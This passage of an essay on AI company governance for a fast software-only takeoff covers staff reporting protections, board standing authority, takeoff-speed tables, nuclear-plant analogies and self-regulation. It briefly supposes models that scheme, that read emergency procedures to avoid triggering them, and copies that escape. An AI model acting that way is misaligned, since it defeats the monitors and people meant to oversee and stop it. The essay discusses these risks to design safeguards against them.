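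A company also needs a rule to protect the finances of staff who make reports. It could let them keep the shares they would have earned over the next year if it dismisses them within six months of a report, unless an independent arbitrator finds serious misconduct. One drawback is that some people would make reports just to protect their shares. The arbitrator would have to reject those reports, and a few undeserved payments would cost a trillion-dollar company very little.

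Staff can also prepare without the company's permission. Each might sign a promise to stop work on a certain kind of project once, say, 100 colleagues have signed the same promise. A lawyer would keep the names secret until then, so nobody would have to go first. The promise should name the project and the event that triggers the stoppage, because a general promise to walk out could undermine a board that had ordered a halt. It should also have an early date, while a walkout by 100 people would still stop something.

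## How much preparation is worth at different takeoff speeds

Preparation takes a company's time and attention, and it pays off only if people get the chance to use it. A simple division gives a rough idea of how often they would:

number of decisions = length of the window / reaction time

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has timed any of these institutions in a takeoff.

| Institution | Reaction time | 3-year window | 9-month window | 3-week window |
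|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature passing a new statute | 2 years | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Regulator that already has powers | 90 days | 12 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Unprepared board | 6 weeks | 26 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Board with standing authority | 3 days | 365 | 91 | 7 |

A number below 1 means that the institution would probably act too late.

California took about two years to bring a frontier AI law into force. A state senator introduced the first bill in February 2024, the governor vetoed it, and its replacement, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The Institute for Law & AI warns that major federal legislation may also be years away. Companies usually send summaries to California every ninety days. The average wait for the next meeting of a board that meets quarterly is about six weeks, and a committee on call works under a 72-hour rule.

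Legislatures can pass laws much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2 trillion relief law two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. At that speed, a legislature could pass 19 laws in nine months but only one in three weeks. But everyone could see the pandemic, and Congress already knew how to send people money. In a software-only takeoff, legislators might not know that anything had happened, let alone what to require.

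The three-day figure for the prepared board is also optimistic, because it counts only from when the directors hear the news. If the company's estimate of its progress multiple reaches them four weeks late, their real reaction time is 31 days. They can then make eight decisions in nine months, only two more than the unprepared board, and none in three weeks. A company that sets up a fast committee therefore has to speed up its measurements too.

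### Where preparation helps most

More decisions are not always better. Suppose the company needs one careful decision for each of the ten software doublings in the earlier worked example, such as whether the next research model may take over. Any decisions beyond ten add nothing. Counting only whole decisions, the gain from preparing the board is:

| Window | Unprepared board | Board with standing authority | Gain |
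|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 weeks | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 weeks | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 months | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 years | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Preparation helps most when the window lasts between about a month and six weeks. The gain disappears once the window reaches 14 months, because even a slow board can then make all ten decisions. It also disappears in a takeoff of a day or two, because no committee can meet in time. Only safeguards that engineers had already built into the systems, such as a limit on computing power or an automatic freeze, would help.

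In a slow takeoff, public bodies have time to act and a company can build its institutions along the way. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, makes the usual argument that a slow takeoff gives people time to fix problems they find in their safety methods before AI becomes much more powerful. But a slow takeoff looks much like a fast one at first. A company that waits to see which one it is in, and then needs two months to recruit directors and an adviser, could use up most of the time it has if the takeoff is fast.

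The table also assumes the doublings are evenly spaced. If they accelerate as in the earlier example (λ−β = 0.2) and the window lasts nine months, the first doubling takes 47 days and the tenth takes 14. The unprepared board still makes six decisions, but none during the third, sixth, eighth or tenth doubling. In a three-week window, the last five doublings take one week in total, and even the prepared board can decide only twice in that week.

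Directors will probably also make worse decisions late in the takeoff. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of governance assume that the people in charge are roughly as capable as those they govern. By the last few doublings, directors would need AI to explain what the research models were doing, and would have trouble telling whether the explanation was true. So they should use their early decisions to set limits that still apply later.

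A company can also lengthen the window. If it has to wait two weeks before each of ten promotions, a three-week takeoff stretches to 23 weeks. An unprepared board then has time for three decisions instead of none, and a regulator has time for one. Waiting works only while no rival overtakes the company, but it helps every institution, including those outside the company.

### Two forecasts of speed

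The value of this preparation depends on how likely each takeoff speed is, and forecasters disagree. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 40% chance of at least three years of progress within four months, and about a 60% chance of it within one year. They assume a tenfold gain a year, so three years of progress is about ten doublings. Their forecast therefore implies about a 40% chance that the takeoff lasts four months or less, a 20% chance that it lasts between four months and a year, and a 40% chance that it takes longer or doesn't happen.

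AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) projects a more gradual takeoff. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives less than a year after AI can do all of a company's coding, and a 60% chance that it arrives within three years. His forecast starts from an earlier point than Davidson and Houlden's, since AI may take over coding well before it takes over the rest of the research.

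Lifland's model alone gave a 43% chance that takeoff would take less than three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because AI might also speed up chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. The 43% figure therefore seems more suitable for a software-only takeoff. The model and Lifland's adjusted forecast both give about a 70% chance that takeoff would take more than a year.

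Lifland does not divide the first year at four months, so the weights below assume 10% for takeoffs shorter than four months and 20% for those lasting four months to a year. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives some reason to lower the 10%. It added the time a company needs to retrain its models before it can benefit from better software, and very fast takeoffs became less common in the simulations.

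Three things that people could prepare in advance are scored here by how many of the ten decisions each one adds. Passing a law before a three-year takeoff adds seven, because a regulator can then act on all ten decisions, whereas a law that legislators put off until the takeoff has begun arrives in time for only the last three doublings. The scores for the board come from the previous table. The score of two for automatic stops at every speed is a guess. They work however fast the takeoff is, but they can only stop things, and somebody still has to judge what to do next.

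| Preparation | 3 years | 9 months | 3 weeks | Average, Davidson and Houlden | Average, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law passed beforehand | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Standing authority for the board | 0 | 4 | 7 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Automatic stops | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the averages, every takeoff of more than a year counts as three years long, and every takeoff of four months or less counts as three weeks long.

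Standing authority for the board ranks first under Davidson and Houlden's forecast, just ahead of the law, but last under Lifland's. This result doesn't depend much on how the first year is divided. Swapping Lifland's weights for the two shorter windows raises standing authority to 1.8, which is still last. Anyone who thinks a company's own rules matter more than legislation is therefore assuming a fairly fast takeoff.

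A company deciding what to do this month should still set up the committee, because that takes only a few meetings. It can support a law but can't pass one. The scores also leave out effort, and a law takes many people years of work.

The forecasts in the 2026 update assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically possible. If companies or governments deliberately slow it down, long windows become more likely, which makes legislation more valuable.

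People also disagree about whether there will be an explosion at all. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Using a different probability changes every score in the table by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Both thought society needs a sensible plan either way.

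### What can wait

Some of the measures from the earlier sections are useful at any takeoff speed, while others are useful only if the takeoff is slow. A company with limited time should also ask which measures it could put off until a takeoff has begun and turned out to be slow.

| Measure | Shortest window in which it can help | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stops and limits on computing power | Seconds | No, since a very fast takeoff leaves nothing else |
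| Strong security for model weights | Any | No, it takes too long to build |
| List of events that staff must report | About a day | No, people agree more easily before they have taken sides |
| Board committee on call | 3 days | Only if the window is longer than about 14 months |
| Two-week trial for each new model | 2 weeks | Yes, though it is cheap to start now |
| Full internal audit | 6 weeks | Yes, if the company already has auditors |
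| Regulator with legal powers | 90 days | No, the law behind it takes about two years |
| New statute | 2 years | Only if the takeoff lasts much longer than that |

Work on legislation can't wait because laws take so long to pass, and for the same reason legislation is only useful in slower takeoffs. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare safeguards in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, since legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up.

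*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, has a similar list for society as a whole. It recommends starting early on tools that help people make decisions, on removing rules that keep governments from using advanced AI, and on designing institutions for entirely new problems. It also recommends that decision-makers learn about the subject now, so that they need less time to catch up later. For a board, this may be the easiest preparation. A director who already knows what a progress multiple is can start work on the decision on the first day of an emergency, without having to learn the terms first.

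Most of the measures that work at every speed are also useful if no takeoff happens. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that this question is the right one for AI safety to focus on. Someone who agrees with Smith would still want a company to protect its weights and stop agents that attack other people's computers.

### Nuclear operators can act first

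American nuclear plants have used standing authority for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects the plants, describes this authority in its *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*. It expects operators to shut down a reactor by hand whenever its safety is in jeopardy, without asking anyone's permission.

In an emergency, a senior operator may break the terms of a nuclear plant's licence if necessary to protect the public and if nothing the licence allows would obviously protect them as well. The operator does not need the NRC's approval first, but must report the action within an hour. This arrangement would suit an AI company well. The head of evaluation could freeze a model immediately and tell the board within an hour.

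The plants work hard to make this authority usable. A crew is always on shift, and if someone doesn't turn up, the plant has two hours to restore the minimum number. Operators take an exam every year and must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must spend 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. A company director who joins one emergency call a year has far less practice.

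Nuclear plant operators can shut down a reactor on their own, but they may need outside approval to restart it after a serious safety failure. *NRC's Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes three plants, Millstone, Salem and Cooper, whose companies had shut them down and could not restart them without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Ginns and colleagues want the same rule for AI research, so that companies could pause it on their own but might need outside approval to resume.

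Authority does not help if people misunderstand what is happening. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost much of its cooling water. The emergency cooling came on as designed. The crew had all the authority they needed, but according to the NRC, they misread the situation and cut the flow to a trickle. By the time they understood, hours later, the reactor was beyond repair. A presidential commission concluded that without the human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident.

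An AI company could easily make the same mistake if a monitor froze a research run and the staff on duty, sure it was a false alarm, switched the monitor off. Overriding an automatic stop should therefore be much harder than triggering one.

After the accident, the industry rewrote its emergency procedures around symptoms. Operators respond to what the instruments show, even if they don't yet know the cause, so the procedures cover many accidents that nobody predicted. An AI company could do the same with a rule such as "Freeze the run if agents communicate outside approved channels." Staff could follow it in the middle of the night without first deciding whether the model is scheming, which researchers might argue about for months.

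The accident also led the NRC to call for simulator tests in operator licensing, according to its *Operating Personnel Licensing and Requalification*, and plants added a technical adviser to each shift. The NRC says these and other changes significantly improved safety. That is plausible, but the NRC was judging its own programmes, and so many things changed at once that nobody can say how much the drills contributed. Human error was still behind about three in four significant events at nuclear plants between 1995 and 1999.

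### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

Engineers understand reactors much better than they understand frontier AI. The physics doesn't change from one month to the next, and a simulator can reproduce most of the accidents operators might face. An AI company would be rehearsing for a model that nobody has built yet. Unlike a reactor, that model might be able to read the emergency procedures and change its behaviour to avoid triggering them.

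Shutting down has different consequences too. A reactor is fairly safe once it has been off for long enough with its cooling still running. A company that stops a model may still have thousands of its agents' changes in the code, and it can't recall a copy that has already escaped. An electricity company loses money during a shutdown, but it doesn't usually worry that a competitor will gain a permanent advantage in the meantime.

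Pesce (2026), in *Delayed Neutrons*, compares the speed of self-improving AI with that of a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Nearly all appear immediately, but fewer than one in a hundred arrive seconds or longer afterwards, when fragments of the split atoms decay. Reactors are designed to need these late neutrons to keep the reaction going, which slows changes in power enough for people and machines to control them. Pesce argues that certain delays similarly keep self-improving AI governable by giving institutions time to respond, and that these delays are disappearing.

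Long training runs are a fairly large delay of this kind. Chan and colleagues note that a run can take three months or more, though companies can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. In a reactor, physics will always provide the delay, but an AI company has to choose to keep its own, for example by waiting two weeks before each promotion, and it will be under pressure to give that up.

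The reactor evidence is therefore good evidence for letting people stop something dangerous without asking first, and for making them practise doing so. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would recognise the danger in an AI system.

### Rules under pressure

People can break even a legally binding rule when following it costs money. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the licence for one reactor barred workers from moving used fuel until 150 hours after a shutdown, so that the fuel could cool. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), they often moved it sooner. A plant earns nothing while it refuels, so each day saved was probably worth a lot.

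The NRC's *Administrative Controls and Operational Practices* says the regulator believes violations of procedure are infrequent and rarely deliberate, but does not know their exact extent. If a regulator with inspectors on site can't be certain, an AI company's board should not assume that staff follow every rule it wrote last year.

A two-week wait before promoting a model would come under more pressure than a six-day wait at a power plant, because a rival might be only weeks behind. The company can make the wait harder to skip by building it into the permissions system, so that promoting the model early requires two signatures and automatically notifies the board. It can also check the system's records for exceptions every month. If a rule has had ten exceptions in a year, the company should either enforce it or acknowledge that it is not in effect.

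Automatic stops are less vulnerable because nobody has to choose to use them. American stock exchanges introduced automatic pauses in trading after the crash of 1987. Under today's rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, except in the last part of the session. This happened four times in March 2020, and nobody had to persuade the exchanges that the falls were serious enough. A pause in stock trading can end automatically, but a frozen research model should stay frozen until somebody has looked at it.

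Standing authority can also be too strong. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could use it against every company except a favoured one. Inside a company, a director might use an emergency halt to win an argument about strategy. Requiring a short expiry date and a written reason for each halt would limit such misuse but not prevent it entirely.

### Would only technical work matter?

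Some people think that only technical safety work would matter in a fast takeoff, because the models would be either safe or unsafe before any committee could meet. This is mostly right for a takeoff of a few days. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute expects roughly that speed, saying in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches RSI Initiative* that self-improvement will compress years of development into days.

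If half of Davidson and Houlden's fastest takeoffs were over in two days, the average score for the board's standing authority in the table of preparations would fall from 3.6 to 2.2, barely above automatic stops. But a two-day takeoff would have to avoid nearly all retraining and slow experiments, so it seems much less likely than one lasting a few months.

Even in the fastest takeoff, someone has to choose the technical safeguards. Engineers can build an automatic freeze in a few weeks, but managers decide whether to switch it on, how sensitive to make it and who can turn it off. They also decide how many chips alignment research gets in the years beforehand. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* recommends strong policy and technical safeguards in advance, with the technical ones in place before AI takes over the research. A company that expects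 a very fast takeoff should therefore do its governance work earlier and devote more of it to technical safeguards.

### Does self-rule keep the law away?

A company that governs itself well may persuade others that no law is necessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments in which they told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes that companies had adopted. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

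In a 2019 piece for Stanford's business school, Malhotra explains that firms may regulate themselves to signal that they have a problem under control. For example, automatic trading pauses on stock exchanges may keep governments from imposing a tax.

The September 2026 accord between President Trump and six AI companies is uncomfortably close to the case where the effect on support for a law was strongest, because it covered several of the leading companies at once and required little of them. An internal committee that one company sets up and hardly mentions in public should have much less effect.

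Voluntary action could also have the opposite effect. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), a study of practices such as cage-free eggs, people may decide that companies have solved the problem, or they may notice for the first time that there is a problem for the law to solve. The study also mentions research suggesting that self-regulation can sometimes be better for society because it costs less to run, as long as the companies are sincere. Outsiders can check so little in the AI industry that they would have difficulty judging whether companies meet that condition.

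The scores give a rough threshold for when setting up the committee would do more harm than good by making the law less likely. Under Lifland's forecast, standing authority for the board adds 1.5 decisions and a law passed beforehand adds 5.5, so the threshold is a cut of about 27 percentage points in the chance of the law (1.5/5.5). Under Davidson and Houlden's forecast, the committee adds 3.6 and the law adds 3.4, so the committee would be worth having even if it made the law impossible.

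One committee is unlikely to cause a drop of 27 points, but an industry-wide accord might if politicians treat it as a substitute for legislation. A company can reduce the danger by supporting a specific bill when it announces its own rules, and by stating plainly the limits of those rules, such as that its committee can't stop a rival and that a later board could abolish it. Legislators could also copy rules that have worked inside a company, which might save them some of the two years.

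### Drills and experience

Nobody has experienced a software-only takeoff, so a drill can only test the parts people already know about. It can show that a director doesn't answer the phone, that two managers each thought the other would give the order, or that the chips take nine hours to go idle, but not how directors would behave when the danger is real, their shares are falling and the model's explanation of its own behaviour is better than theirs.

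Drills also tend to get easier over time, because the people who write them want them to go well and the participants learn what to expect. Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, which are more useful if the players sometimes lose. An outsider should write the scenario. Some exercises should have no correct answer or turn out to be false alarms, so that the directors don't learn that halting is always the right response.

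Nuclear operators get both kinds of practice, since they have to pass exams and work regular shifts. An AI company can do something similar by using its emergency procedure for ordinary decisions. If it starts using a new model internally every two months, the committee can meet within 72 hours each time, read the logs and vote on whether the model may take over any research. After a year, its members would have made six real decisions, and the company would know how long each one took.
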